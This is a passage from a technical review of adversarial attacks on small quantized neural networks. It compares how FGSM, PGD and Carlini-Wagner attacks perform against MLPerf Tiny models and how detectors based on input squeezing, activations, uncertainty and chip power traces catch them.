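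Both attacks did much less damage on visual wake words than on CIFAR-10. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a two-class network is harder to fool because it has a single boundary and no nearby alternative classes. But Costa and Pinto cut int-8 accuracy on this task to 3.3% with smaller changes, using L∞ Carlini-Wagner examples computed on the float version of the network, so having two classes can't be the main reason.

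Poor surrogates are a better explanation. The visual wake words surrogates classified only 70% to 72% of images correctly, compared with 85.6% for the target. They agreed with the target on 79% to 82% of images, which is less impressive than the 83% to 84% agreement on CIFAR-10 because random guessing would agree about half the time with two classes but only a tenth of the time with ten. How well the attacker knows the target seems to matter more here than the choice between FGSM and PGD.

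### Is the surrogate attack specific to quantized hardware?

Huckelberry and colleagues conclude that their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. It did more damage to the int-8 CIFAR-10 network than any of Costa and Pinto's grey-box attacks, but less to the float network.

Their own figures do not support that conclusion. Under PGD, the int-8 CIFAR-10 network lost 47.3 points and the float network lost 44.6. Averaged over both attacks and both tasks, the loss was about 26 points for int-8 and 25 for float. Huckelberry and colleagues even say that the CIFAR-10 examples transfer equally well to both versions.

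Quantization weakened the other attacks. The L∞ version of Square Attack lowered the float CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 82.2 points but the int-8 network's by only 5.2. ZOO's effect fell from 63.6 points on the float network to zero on the int-8 one. Rounding hampers both attacks but not one computed on a floating-point surrogate, so the surrogate attack is better described as unaffected by quantization than as specific to it.

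The comparison with grey-box attacks also involves different budgets. The surrogate attack could change each value by up to 0.03, while Square Attack's largest change on the int-8 CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.01. Some of the surrogate attack's 42-point lead over Square Attack may come from its larger budget. The networks also differed, since Costa and Pinto's int-8 version started from 87.5% clean accuracy. The float result is more convincing despite these differences, because Square Attack did more damage there with a smaller change, although it had more information through its access to the class probabilities.

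The surrogate attack's clearest advantage is that it needs only 50,000 queries in total, however many images the attacker later alters. Huckelberry and colleagues estimated that these queries would take 3.4 hours for the CIFAR-10 network on the slowest of three microcontroller boards, compared with 67.8 hours for the L∞ version of Square Attack. The ratio implies about a million queries for Square Attack, or 1,000 per image if the estimate covers 1,000 images. On that assumption, the surrogate attack saves queries only when the attacker alters more than 50 images.

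### Carlini-Wagner on other small networks

Zarras et al. ran all three attacks on five networks, none of them from MLPerf Tiny. The table shows by how many percentage points each attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy.

| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 39% | 24 | 32 | 12 |
| LeNet | 48% | 29 | 37 | 18 |
| Simple convolutional | 61% | 43 | 43 | 45 |
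| MobileNetV2 | 18% | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| VGG11 | 50% | 31 | 38 | 15 |

PGD did at least as much damage as FGSM to every network, which fits the MLPerf Tiny result. Carlini-Wagner looks weakest on three of the five, probably because its searches didn't finish, as with VGG11 on handwritten digits. The MobileNetV2 row is little use for judging any attack because the network was right only 18% of the time before it was attacked.

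On handwritten digits, FGSM often did more damage than PGD, the reverse of the usual order. FGSM lowered the fully connected network's accuracy by 68 points, while PGD lowered it by only 33. If both attacks had the same perturbation budget, PGD's steps were probably too small or too few to use all of it. With untuned settings, the results reflect the settings more than the strength of the attacks.

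*On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) provides a more useful comparison of FGSM and Carlini-Wagner L2 attacks, using simulated quantized networks. The researchers computed and tested each adversarial example on the same network, starting from 1,000 images that it classified correctly. They ran the experiment three times and averaged the results. The distances below are averages over successful attacks on 8-bit networks.

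| Network | Attack | Accuracy | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 29.9% | 2.74 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0.1% | 0.155 | 0.020 |
| Small network, digits | FGSM | 67.8% | 5.13 | 0.25 |
| Small network, digits | Carlini-Wagner L2 | 19.0% | 3.83 | 0.897 |

On CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner did more damage than FGSM while changing the images less in both norms. But it needed more computation, because it could take up to 500 steps per image (25 for each of 20 values of c), while FGSM takes one.

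The difference in size is somewhat exaggerated because FGSM always uses its whole budget, even when a smaller change would work. On the float version of the network, halving FGSM's budget from 0.05 to 0.025 raised accuracy only from 11.9% to 12.7%. But Carlini-Wagner still reduced accuracy to 0% with a smaller average largest change, 0.014.

On the digits, which attack does more damage depends on the norm. Carli​ni-Wagner did more damage with a smaller L2 change, but it altered at least one pixel by almost the full range from black to white. Under an L∞ budget of 0.25, most of its successes might not count. Even with no limit on the size of the change, it failed on 19% of images, probably because 25 steps were too few.

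These networks are only a rough guide to int-8 chips because their first and last layers were unquantized and each network was trained from scratch. Under FGSM, the 16-bit CIFAR-10 network kept 36.7% accuracy, the 8-bit network 29.9% and the 1-bit network 13.7%. If coarser rounding were what stopped FGSM, accuracy should have been higher at lower bit widths.

Carlini-Wagner's success here is also weak evidence of how well it would work through a surrogate. In an earlier study by the same team, adversarial examples generally transferred poorly between quantized and full-precision networks. In *TREND* (2020), CIFAR-10 networks that rounded their inputs to one or two bits resisted transferred examples from both PGD and Carlini-Wagner L2. Neither the 2024 study nor Huckelberry and colleagues' experiment tested both PGD and Carlini-Wagner, so it remains unclear which does more damage to an int-8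 MLPerf Tiny network.

### Does small size itself make a network weaker?

*TinyML has a Security Problem*, an undated UCLA student project by Saha, Pahwa and Ammar, compared ten TinyML networks with 13 larger ones under FGSM and PGD. The networks classified images, spoken keywords or human activities recorded by wearable sensors. Overall, the TinyML networks were 4.4 to 11.4 percentage points less robust under FGSM and 1.0 to 10.9 points less robust under PGD.

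This is weak evidence about the effect of size. The "large" and "TinyML" groups overlap in size, since one "large" keyword network has 95,000 parameters and one TinyML image network has 570,000. The groups also differ in their tasks, with half of the TinyML networks recognizing activities, compared with three of the 13 large ones. If activity networks are easier to fool for reasons other than size, the overall average will make small networks look weak.

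Saha and colleagues found no significant correlation between network size and robustness across applications, although they say TinyML networks were less robust on average within each application. Even networks for the same application differed in architecture, training and type of input.

Their measure of robustness is another problem because it counts how often the prediction stays the same under attack, whether or not it was right. A network that always gave the same answer would therefore score 100%. One activity network, ProtoNN, scored 78% for robustness with a clean accuracy of only 72%.

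*Enhancing TinyML Security* (Shah, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion, that model size has little effect, but its evidence is no better suited to the question. The study used only FGSM, on a digit network of about 1.5 MB and a gesture network of about 84 kB. At ε = 0.1, FGSM fooled the digit network 24.5% of the time and the gesture network 31.4%. At ε of about 0.3, it fooled the digit network more often, 67.9% of the time compared with 53.4% for the gesture network. The tasks and input scales differ too much for either comparison to isolate the effect of size.

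Their experiment shows that moving a network to a small device does not necessarily protect it. The gesture network misclassified 95.76% of inputs at ε = 0.9 both on a PC and on an ESP32 microcontroller. A fairer test of network size would be to train wide and narrow versions of one architecture on the same data, then attack them with the same budgets.

### Keyword spotting and anomaly detection

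No published study appears to rank the three attacks on the MLPerf Tiny keyword network. Saha and colleagues attacked it with FGSM and PGD, but they report no separate number for it in their text or tables. The closest results come from other speech networks.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports a PGD attack that reduced a network's accuracy from 99% to zero. The network recognizes "up", "down", "left" and "right" in recordings from Speech Commands, a dataset that MLPerf Tiny also uses. The researchers perturbed the spectrogram, a grid of the sound's strength at each frequency over time. They converted it back into sound, computed a new spectrogram from that sound and confirmed that the attack still worked.

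That conversion is necessary because a keyword network doesn't receive sound directly. A one-second recording at the dataset's usual rate contains 16,000 samples. The chip cuts it into 49 short, overlapping windows and describes each with ten numbers, which gives the network its 490 inputs. An attacker can perturb either the samples or the features:

- Perturbing the features is simpler, because the attacker needs gradients for only 490 numbers. But the result is not a sound, and the closest real sound may produce different features or be noticeably different to a listener. Overlapping windows share samples, so an attacker can't always change one window's features and leave its neighbours alone.
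- Perturbing the samples produces a sound that the attacker can play. The attacker treats the feature calculation as extra layers at the front of the network and carries the gradient back through them to all 16,000 samples.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* took the first route, using the Griffin-Lim method to recover a sound. The method has to estimate the phase, or timing, of each wave because a spectrogram that stores only strength lacks it. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (2022), Carlini and Wagner perturbed the waveform directly in a later attack on speech recognition. Other researchers then improved that attack by hiding the changes behind louder parts of the recording, where people are less likely to hear them.

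A perturbation budget for audio samples is not equivalent to one for features. Keyword features usually come from logarithms of the sound's energy, so a faint hiss during silence can change the samples only slightly but the features a lot. For example, raising the energy from 0.0001 to 0.001 shifts the logarithm as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1. Comparing PGD on features with Carlini-Wagner on samples would therefore be a poor test of which algorithm is stronger.

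The effect of an attack on larger speech recognizers can depend heavily on the network. The 2022 survey describes an experiment in which FGSM raised the word error rate of DeepSpeech2 by 78% but that of a Transformer-based recognizer by only 7%. PGD broke DeepSpeech2 completely, yet fooling the Transformer remained impractical. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) comes closer to the keyword task, with Carlini-Wagner and PGD attacks on Speech Commands at several perturbation limits. However, it was meant to test a defence and did not use the MLPerf Tiny DS-CNN.

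Published attack results for the suite's anomaly detector seem to be missing altogether. Attackers could target this autoencoder's anomaly score instead of a margin. The score is the reconstruction error, which for an input x is

E(x) = ‖x − A(x)‖²

where A(x) is the autoencoder's reconstruction. An attacker who wants a faulty machine to sound normal would lower E. FGSM would take one step against the sign of E's gradient, and PGD would take several. Carlini-Wagner would look for the smallest change that brings E below the alarm threshold.

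How damaging an attack appears also depends on the metric. Suppose two normal recordings score 8 and 10, and two faulty ones score 12 and 15. Every faulty recording scores above every normal one, so the AUC is 1. An attack that lowers the faulty scores to 9 and 11 reduces the AUC only to 0.75, because three of the four faulty-normal pairs are still in the right order. But if the alarm threshold is 11.5, the detector catches both faults before the attack and neither afterward.

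## Detecting attacks from the input and the model's own signals

Which attack is hardest to detect can depend on the images and on the attack's settings. On CIFAR-10, most of the detectors discussed here do worse against FGSM or PGD than against Carlini-Wagner, even though Carlini-Wagner is designed to make the smallest change that fools the model. On larger photographs, many do worst against Carlini-Wagner.

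### Detection rates and false alarms

The detectability of an attack is the share of its successful adversarial examples that a detector flags at a stated false-positive rate, which is the share of clean inputs it flags by mistake. The false-positive rate must be stated because a detector flags inputs that score above a threshold, and lowering the threshold raises both rates. On CIFAR-10, the detector in *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) caught 84.5% of successful attacks at a false-positive rate of 4.9%, but only 61.9% at 1.3%.

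An attack's detectability is different from its visibility to people. People cannot see the changes that Carlini-Wagner L2 makes to CIFAR-10 images, but the same detector flagged all of these examples in its test. It flagged only 21% of FGSM examples, even though their changes had about three times the L2 norm.

Even a low false-positive rate can make a detector useless. A camera that classifies 30 frames a second processes 108,000 frames an hour, so a 1% false-positive rate gives about 1,080 false alarms an hour. If an attacker alters 100 of those frames and the detector catches 95, only about 8% of the alarms are real.

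One remedy is to wait for repeated flags. Sateesan and Dushku (2026), in *TERMon*, a hardware monitor for small networks, raise an alarm only when at least two of the last three inputs look suspicious. If each clean input has a probability p of a false flag, the probability of a false alarm in any three inputs is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p at 1.03%, the formula gives about 0.03%, or 34 alarms an hour at 30 frames a second. It assumes the flags are independent, but successive video frames are nearly identical, so a clean scene that causes one false flag will probably cause several. The rule also misses an attack that lasts a single frame.

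Many papers report only the AUC, here the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random clean input. The AUC covers all thresholds, including ones with far too many false alarms. Sateesan and Dushku used how evenly the network spread its probabilities to distinguish photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. The AUC was 0.836, but at a 1% false-positive rate the method caught only 2.8% of the house numbers.

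The false-positive rate can also change after installation. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) set a threshold on 5,000 clean images, aiming for 5% false positives, and measured 5.58% on another 5,000. On other kinds of clean images, the same threshold could flag far too many, but recalibrating on the new images brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%. A doorbell camera might need a new threshold after moving from a bright porch to a dim hallway.

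### Simplifying the input and comparing the answers

Simplifying a clean image should barely change the network's prediction, but it may undo an attack. Xu and colleagues' feature-squeezing detector uses this difference:

1. Run the network on the image and keep the class probabilities.
2. Make a simplified, or "squeezed", copy and run the network on that.
3. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The score is between 0 and 2.
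4. Repeat with other ways of simplifying the image and keep the highest score.
5. Flag the image if that score is above the threshold.

For example, suppose the network gives an attacked cat photograph probabilities of 0.95 for "dog", 0.04 for "cat" and 0.01 for everything else. After squeezing, the probabilities are 0.17, 0.80 and 0.03. The score is 0.78 + 0.76 + 0.02 = 1.56, above the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14, so the detector flags the image.

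The CIFAR-10 detector makes three squeezed copies of the image. For the first, it rounds the colour values to five bits. For the second, it applies a median filter, which replaces each value with the median of a 2×2 window. Xu and colleagues take the higher of the two middle values, so a window containing 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and an altered value of 0.95 gives 0.32. For the third, it uses non-local means, which finds similar patches elsewhere in the image and averages them.

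The table gives detection rates for successful attacks. For Carlini-Wagner, it uses the versions that aimed for the next class in the list.

| Attack | Digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| Basic iterative method | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | – | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 100% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 100% | 100% | 91.5% |
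| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 91.1% | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| False-positive rate | 4.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% |

Xu and colleagues started with 100 images per attack and used half the results to test the detector. The CIFAR-10 detection rates therefore come from only about 40 to 50 successful examples per attack, but the gap between FGSM and Carlini-Wagner is far too large to be due to chance.

The choice of squeezer matters more for L0 attacks than for L2 attacks. On CIFAR-10, rounding to five bits alone caught 81% of Carlini-Wagner L2 examples but only 10% of L0 examples, which contain a few large changes that survive rounding. The median filter alone caught 98% of both.

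Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and the basic iterative method escape detection because they make larger changes to the input. A change across many values can keep much of its effect after rounding, as it can with int-8 rounding, if the clean values are spread evenly within the rounding steps.

On the digits, FGSM changed pixels by much more, about 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the detector still caught every successful example. Most pixels in the digit images are nearly black or white, and rounding to one bit removes even a change of 0.30 from a pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8.

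The size of the changes doesn't fully explain detection rates, though. On CIFAR-10, the basic iterative method made smaller changes than Carlini-Wagner L∞ (average L2 norm 0.37 versus 0.45, L∞ norm 0.008 versus 0.012). The detector caught only 55% of the basic iterative method's examples, compared with 98% of Carlini-Wagner's.

Another possible explanation is the attacker's goal. FGSM, the basic iterative method and DeepFool were untargeted, while the Carlini-Wagner attacks were targeted at a chosen class. On both colour datasets, the three untargeted attacks were the hardest to detect. An untargeted attack can push an image into whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, and squeezing may undo such errors less often. The untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks that Costa and Pinto used could therefore be harder to detect than the table suggests.

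### Measuring unusual activations

A second kind of detector checks whether the network's hidden activations look normal for the class it predicted. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, first save the last hidden layer's activations for the training images. When a new image arrives, they compare its activations with the saved ones for the predicted class. The score is a kernel density:

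density = sum of exp(−d² / σ²)

where d is the distance to each saved set of activations and σ controls how quickly the influence of distant ones fades. A low density is suspicious.

Suppose σ is 1 and the class "dog" has three saved images. A real dog image at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 from them has a density of 0.78 + 0.37 + 0.11, or about 1.25. An altered cat image at distances of 2, 2.5 and 3 has a density of about 0.02, even though the network may be equally confident that it shows a dog.

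Pushing an image further past the decision boundary can make this signal stronger. When Feinman and colleagues ran the basic iterative method on CIFAR-10 and stopped as soon as the network made a mistake, the density was lower than for the original image in 76.4% of cases. This rose to 98.8% when they continued the attack well past that point.

Yun and colleagues instead check whether the model's layers are consistent with one another. In their recovery testing, small networks trained on clean images reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. An adversarial example often produces a large reconstruction error at one or a few layers. A companion score, logit-layer testing, measures how much the output changes relative to the hidden activations under slight, learned transformations of the image.

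### Reading confidence and uncertainty

The simplest check is to flag an image when the network's highest probability is low. This works poorly against attacks tuned to produce high-confidence errors. Xu and colleagues tuned their attacks this way in their CIFAR-10 tests, since a detector could easily reject low-confidence errors. The network's average confidence was 92.2% on clean images, 84.9% on FGSM examples and 97.9% on Carlini-Wagner L2 examples.

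Feinman and colleagues measure uncertainty with dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout is normally turned off after training, but they leave it on, run the image 50 times and measure how much the predictions vary. If two runs both give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two classes, the variance is zero. If the second run instead gives 0.3 and 0.7, the variance summed over both classes is 0.18.

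The full detector combines this uncertainty with the kernel density in a simple classifier trained on clean, noisy and attacked images. The table gives the detector's AUC. The Carlini-Wagner results are for the L0 version of the attack.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.906 | 0.722 | 0.890 |
| Basic iterative, stops at first error | 0.972 | 0.811 | 0.821 |
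| Basic iterative, continues past it | 0.821 | 0.954 | 0.999 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 0.979 | 0.922 | 0.928 |

Carlini-Wagner is not the hardest attack to detect on any of the three datasets. FGSM is the hardest on CIFAR-10, although its average L2 norm there is 2.74, the largest of any attack in the table. A larger change to the input is therefore not always easier to detect.

Whether an attack continues past the first error also affects which signal detects it. On CIFAR-10, the attack that stopped at the first error raised the network's uncertainty in 83.4% of cases, while the one that continued raised it in only 4.0%. Because the continued attack usually made the network more certain than it was about the original image, a detector that used only uncertainty would have missed most of these attacks, even though the attacked images had unusually low densities.

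Sateesan and Dushku combine eight simpler measurements for each image, including the brightness and contrast of the input, a few summaries of the hidden activations, the highest probability and the gap between the top two classes. For each class, they record the range of each measurement on clean images. Their monitor flags an image if any measurement falls outside the range for the predicted class.

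The test used a CIFAR-10 network with about 600,000 parameters and attacked it with FGSM and ten-step PGD, both with a budget of 8/255. At a false-positive rate of 1.03%, the detector caught 16.1% of successful PGD examples but only 1.3% of successful FGSM examples, so it flagged FGSM barely more often than clean images. When the detector used one set of ranges for all classes instead of separate ranges for each class, PGD detection fell to 4.1%. Many PGD examples apparently produced values that were normal overall but not for the class the network had chosen.

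### Is Carlini-Wagner the hardest to detect?

Yun and colleagues' comparison is the broadest because it covers several detectors on both small and large images. The table shows the AUC for FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, in that order. DkNN compares an input's hidden activations with those of its nearest neighbours, and LNG builds a graph of such neighbours. BEYOND compares altered copies of the image using a large separate network.

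| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| DkNN | 0.616 / 0.512 / 0.615 | 0.892 / 0.780 / 0.689 |
| LNG | 0.999 / 0.914 / 0.897 | 0.995 / 0.984 / 0.861 |
| BEYOND | 0.989 / 0.993 / 0.992 | 0.976 / 0.963 / 0.955 |
| Recovery testing | 0.999 / 0.969 / 1.000 | 0.943 / 1.000 / 0.922 |
| Logit-layer testing | 0.975 / 0.986 / 0.971 | 0.962 / 0.979 / 0.941 |

Eight detectors in the full comparison have CIFAR-10 results for all three attacks. PGD was the hardest to detect for five of them, Carlini-Wagner for two and FGSM for one. On ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner was the hardest to detect for eight of nine detectors.

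Image size may explain part of the reversal. FGSM and PGD had the same L∞ budgets on both datasets, but a 256×256 ImageNet image has 64 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. Changing every value by the same amount therefore gives an L2 norm eight times as large. Carlini-Wagner only has to change an image enough to reach the decision boundary, and in Xu and colleagues' experiments its L2 changes were 2.3 times as large on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. Visual wake words images lie between the two in size.

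Attack settings can explain other differences. Yun and colleagues gave FGSM a budget of 0.05 and PGD only 0.02, which may have made PGD harder to detect. Sateesan and Dushku gave both attacks the same budget and found FGSM harder to detect. Raising ε also affects detectors differently, because a larger change is more likely to survive squeezing but can push hidden activations further from normal.

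Carlini-Wagner's confidence setting κ can reorder the attacks too. Take a two-class network, where the attacked image's wrong class leads by exactly κ, and suppose that squeezing restores the correct answer with complete certainty. The squeezing score is then twice the probability of the wrong class:

| κ | Probability of the wrong class | Squeezing score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.24 |
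| 2 | 0.88 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.99 |

With Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14, the detector would miss the κ = 0 example even though squeezing had completely undone the attack. A confidence check would catch it easily. At κ = 2, the confidence looks ordinary, but the squeezing score is well above the threshold. At a much higher κ, squeezing may no longer restore the correct class, and both checks could miss the example, though the attack would have to change the input more. Xu and colleagues used a single confidence setting for each attack, so their results don't show at what κ that would happen.

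Many detectors are much less effective against detector-aware attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of both the detector and the model. All the detection results given here come from attacks designed without regard to the detector.

### What detection costs a microcontroller

The feature squeezing detector for CIFAR-10 runs the network four times per image, once on the original and once on each of three squeezed copies. If one inference takes 100 milliseconds, the maximum speed drops from ten frames a second to 2.5, before counting the time the filters take. A direct version of the non-local means filter would compare 169 patches of nine pixels for every pixel, or about 14 million pixel comparisons per colour channel for a 96×96 image.

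Most of this work adds little to detection. The median filter alone needs only two inferences and caught 83.6% of successful CIFAR-10 attacks, compared with 84.5% for all three squeezers. The device also has to keep the original image until it has made the squeezed copy. For visual wake words, the image takes about 27 kB, roughly a fifth of the RAM on a chip with 128 kB. In their 2024 survey, Huckelberry and colleagues called the efficiency of such preprocessing on TinyML devices an open question.

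Dropout uncertainty could be much slower, since 50 complete runs at 100 milliseconds each take five seconds. A device could reduce this time by running the earlier layers once, saving the result and repeating only the final layers, because Feinman and colleagues placed dropout only after the last pooling layer, near the end of the network. The network must still have dropout layers, a requirement that *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of attacks and defences, describes as a serious limit on the method.

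Kernel density needs storage instead. If the last hidden layer has 64 values, saving them as 8-bit integers for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 3.2 MB, more than the flash of a typical microcontroller. Storing only each class's average activations and one covariance matrix shared by all classes would take about 19 kB in floating point. Sateesan and Dushku's ranges fit in 320 bytes, with two 16-bit limits for each of eight numbers in each of ten classes.

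Yun and colleagues' combined detector is small for its field, adding 1.49 times the parameters of the network it protects, compared with 11.91 times for BEYOND. Its 2.59 million parameters would still take about 2.6 MB in int-8. A detector for a much smaller network might need fewer parameters, but at the same ratio it would still more than double the model's storage.

A detector can also compare the predictions of several versions of the network. Bernhard and colleagues found that a floating-point network and versions quantized to one, two, three and four bits agreed more often on clean images than on FGSM, basic iterative or Carlini-Wagner L2 examples. Storing all five versions would take 42 bits per weight, over five times as much as one int-8 network.

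Int-8 arithmetic can make a detector's threshold unusable. Xu and colleagues' threshold for handwritten digits was 0.0029, but an int-8 network stores probabilities in steps of 1/256, or about 0.0039, so a change of one step in a single output would exceed the threshold. Their CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14 is large enough to avoid this problem. Detectors that read activations seem to tolerate rounding better. In *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021), the AUC of an activation-based detector fell by only 0.001 when the protected network had 6-bit precision, and the detector worked with one bit per parameter.

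Lack of access to the activations can be a bigger obstacle than storage. A company that buys a sealed, licensed model may be unable to read its hidden layers. Paul and Zuzak avoid this problem by measuring the chip's power consumption, which the next section covers.

### Detectors for small devices

*QUTE* (Ghanathe and Wilton, 2024) presents an uncertainty method designed for devices with kilobytes of memory. It adds several small output blocks to the end of a network and compares their predictions, so the device gets an uncertainty estimate from a single pass. On a microcontroller, this reduced latency by an average of 31%. However, the method is meant to detect drops in a model's accuracy, which can have causes other than an attack.

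More recent detectors mostly run on larger hardware. Sateesan and Dushku built their monitor on a programmable chip, where its decision took two clock cycles, but a separate processor ran the network and computed the eight numbers. The estimated on-chip power was 151 milliwatts, three times the 50-milliwatt limit in MLCommons' definition of TinyML. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) detects and suppresses adversarial patches, which concentrate the attack in one part of the image. It runs on a processor while a graphics chip runs the network. Because it targets local patches, it is poorly suited to FGSM or PGD noise spread over the whole image.

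In *VERA*, Chatterjee, Talapatra and colleagues (2026) use hardware performance counters, which record events inside a processor as it runs the network. The device can then prove to a remote model owner that a reading was in the normal range without revealing the reading. The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. A small microcontroller may lack the necessary counters.

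A connected device can leave detection to a server. Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Detection and Classification of Adversarial and Fault-Induced Threats in Split Computing*, run the first layers of a large image network on the device and the rest on a server. The server checks the activations it receives and labels them as clean, attacked or damaged by a hardware fault. The check's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 97.84%, and it added 31.07% to the computation. A doorbell that sends activations to a server for every frame would lose much of the benefit of running the whole network on a microcontroller.

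## Detecting attacks from a chip's power consumption

A microcontroller draws slightly different amounts of current for different images, even when running the same program. A defender can record those differences with a resistor in the supply line and use them to look for attacks without seeing inside the model. Paul and Zuzak report in AdvScan, the main test of this idea on microcontrollers, that they caught nearly every FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner example with no false alarms. If that result holds up, a power-based detector works about equally well against all three attacks. But the paper leaves basic questions open, including whether the statistical test, as printed, could have produced these results.

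### Why power draw depends on the data

A chip stores bits as electric charge. Changing a bit moves some of that charge and uses energy, while leaving it alone uses almost none. The power an operation draws therefore depends partly on how many bits change, a count known as the Hamming distance. If a register holds 15 (00001111 in binary), overwriting it with 14 (00001110) changes one bit, while overwriting it with 16 (00010000) changes five.

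In a neural network, many of these bit changes depend on the activations. Multiplying a weight by an activation of zero adds nothing to the running total, so its bits stay the same, while multiplying by a large activation may change most of them. Two images can therefore produce different patterns of current even when the chip executes the same instructions.

The current changes too quickly for the chip's supply wiring to compensate fully, so each burst of switching causes a small dip in voltage. A resistor in the supply line makes the changes in current easy to measure. With a 10 Ω resistor, a change of 0.1 milliamps changes the voltage across it by 1 millivolt. A series of these measurements is called a power trace. Attackers have long used power traces to recover cryptographic keys. Paul and Zuzak use them to detect adversarial examples, which they argue cause abnormal activations and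 so should leave an abnormal trace.

The premise that adversarial examples look abnormal is weakly supported. The study cited for it is about a different kind of attack, backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a network during training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) re-examined ten detectors and concluded that the properties people had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples are not. A power-based detector could still work well against standard attacks, but some adversarial examples may not look abnormal.

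### How AdvScan works

The defender owns a device with a sealed model, sees its predictions and can wire a resistor to it. Before using the detector, the defender does the following for each class:

1. Run about 100 clean training images of the class and record one power trace for each, covering only the network's final layer.
2. Filter the traces to keep only frequencies within 10 kHz of 26.25 MHz.
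3. Pick one filtered trace at random as the template for the class.
4. Calculate the correlation between the template and each of the other traces. This gives a list of similarity values for clean inputs.

For each new image, the defender records a single trace, filters it and correlates it with the template for the class the network predicted. A t-test compares the resulting similarity with those measured for clean inputs. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the input were clean, and AdvScan flags the input if the p-value is below 10⁻⁵.

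Noise made unfiltered power traces from a clean image and a PGD example look nearly the same. Averaging 150 traces of each kind revealed a difference, but an attacker may send an altered image only once. Paul and Zuzak found a peak at 26.25 MHz in every trace and attributed it to the chip's own activity. After they filtered out all other frequencies, single traces also differed, though they describe the separation as imperfect.

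Paul and Zuzak chose the final layer because it had the lowest p-value when they measured every layer of two networks. They used only one PGD example, so the choice rests on very little data. They marked the start and end of the layer with trigger signals, which the buyer of a sealed model couldn't add to the program. They suggest finding the layer by matching patterns in a longer trace instead, but didn't do this in these experiments.

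### The reported results

Paul and Zuzak tested two microcontrollers, an STM32F303RC with an Arm Cortex-M4 processor and an STM32L562RE with a Cortex-M33. They attacked three networks with these settings:

| Attack | Settings |
|---|---|
| FGSM | ε from 0.01 to 0.1, in steps of 0.01 |
| PGD (L∞) | The same values of ε, with a step size of 0.01 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0, L2 and L∞ | c from 0.1 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1, with κ = 0 |

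Across 318,400 clean and attacked inputs, AdvScan missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms.

| Dataset and network | Inputs per chip | Misses, STM32F303RC | Misses, STM32L562RE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | 46,000 | 4 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 46,000 | 7 | 3 |
| Speech Commands, DS-CNN | 67,200 | 15 | 9 |

That means the detector classified 99.987% of all inputs correctly. The paper's abstract also gives a detection rate of 99.984% for adversarial examples, but this figure matches the overall accuracy on the STM32F303RC, which includes clean inputs.

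A chip that analyses its own power trace takes about 2.6 ms in total, according to Paul and Zuzak. The trace is recorded during inference, which takes 0.96 ms, and the analysis takes another 1.65 ms. A second microcontroller can do the analysis instead, but sending it the 10 kB trace raises the total to 12.6 ms over a fast serial link and 871 ms over a slow one. The device can either hold back its prediction until the check finishes or act immediately and risk a late alarm.

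The analysis time of 1.65 ms is plausible, since it gives the STM32F303RC about 24 clock cycles for each of the trace's 5,000 samples at the chip's top speed of 72 MHz. It also compares well with the time feature squeezing needs for its extra runs of the network.

### What do the 40 misses say about the three attacks?

Paul and Zuzak break down the missed attacks by chip and dataset but not by attack type, so the paper doesn't show whether FGSM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner accounts for most of them. They do plot p-values for each attack on one of the chips, and these fall below the threshold at every attack strength.

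The paper doesn't say how many inputs were clean, but the totals allow a rough limit. The settings above make 50 combinations: ten for FGSM, ten for PGD and ten for each version of Carlini-Wagner. Both totals would match exactly if each chip processed 100 clean inputs per class, plus ten attacked inputs for every pair of true and target classes at every setting. With ten classes, this gives 1,000 clean inputs and 90 × 10 × 50 = 45,000 attacked ones, or 46,000 in all. With the twelve keyword classes, it gives 1,200 + 66,000 = 67,200.

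If that was the design, each of the five attacks contributed 62,400 inputs. Even if all 40 misses came from one attack, AdvScan would have caught more than 99.9% of that attack's examples. Detection rates would therefore differ by less than 0.1 percentage points between attacks, which is too little to rank them by detectability. A majority of misses from Carlini-Wagner wouldn't mean much either, since its three versions would make up 60% of the attacked inputs.

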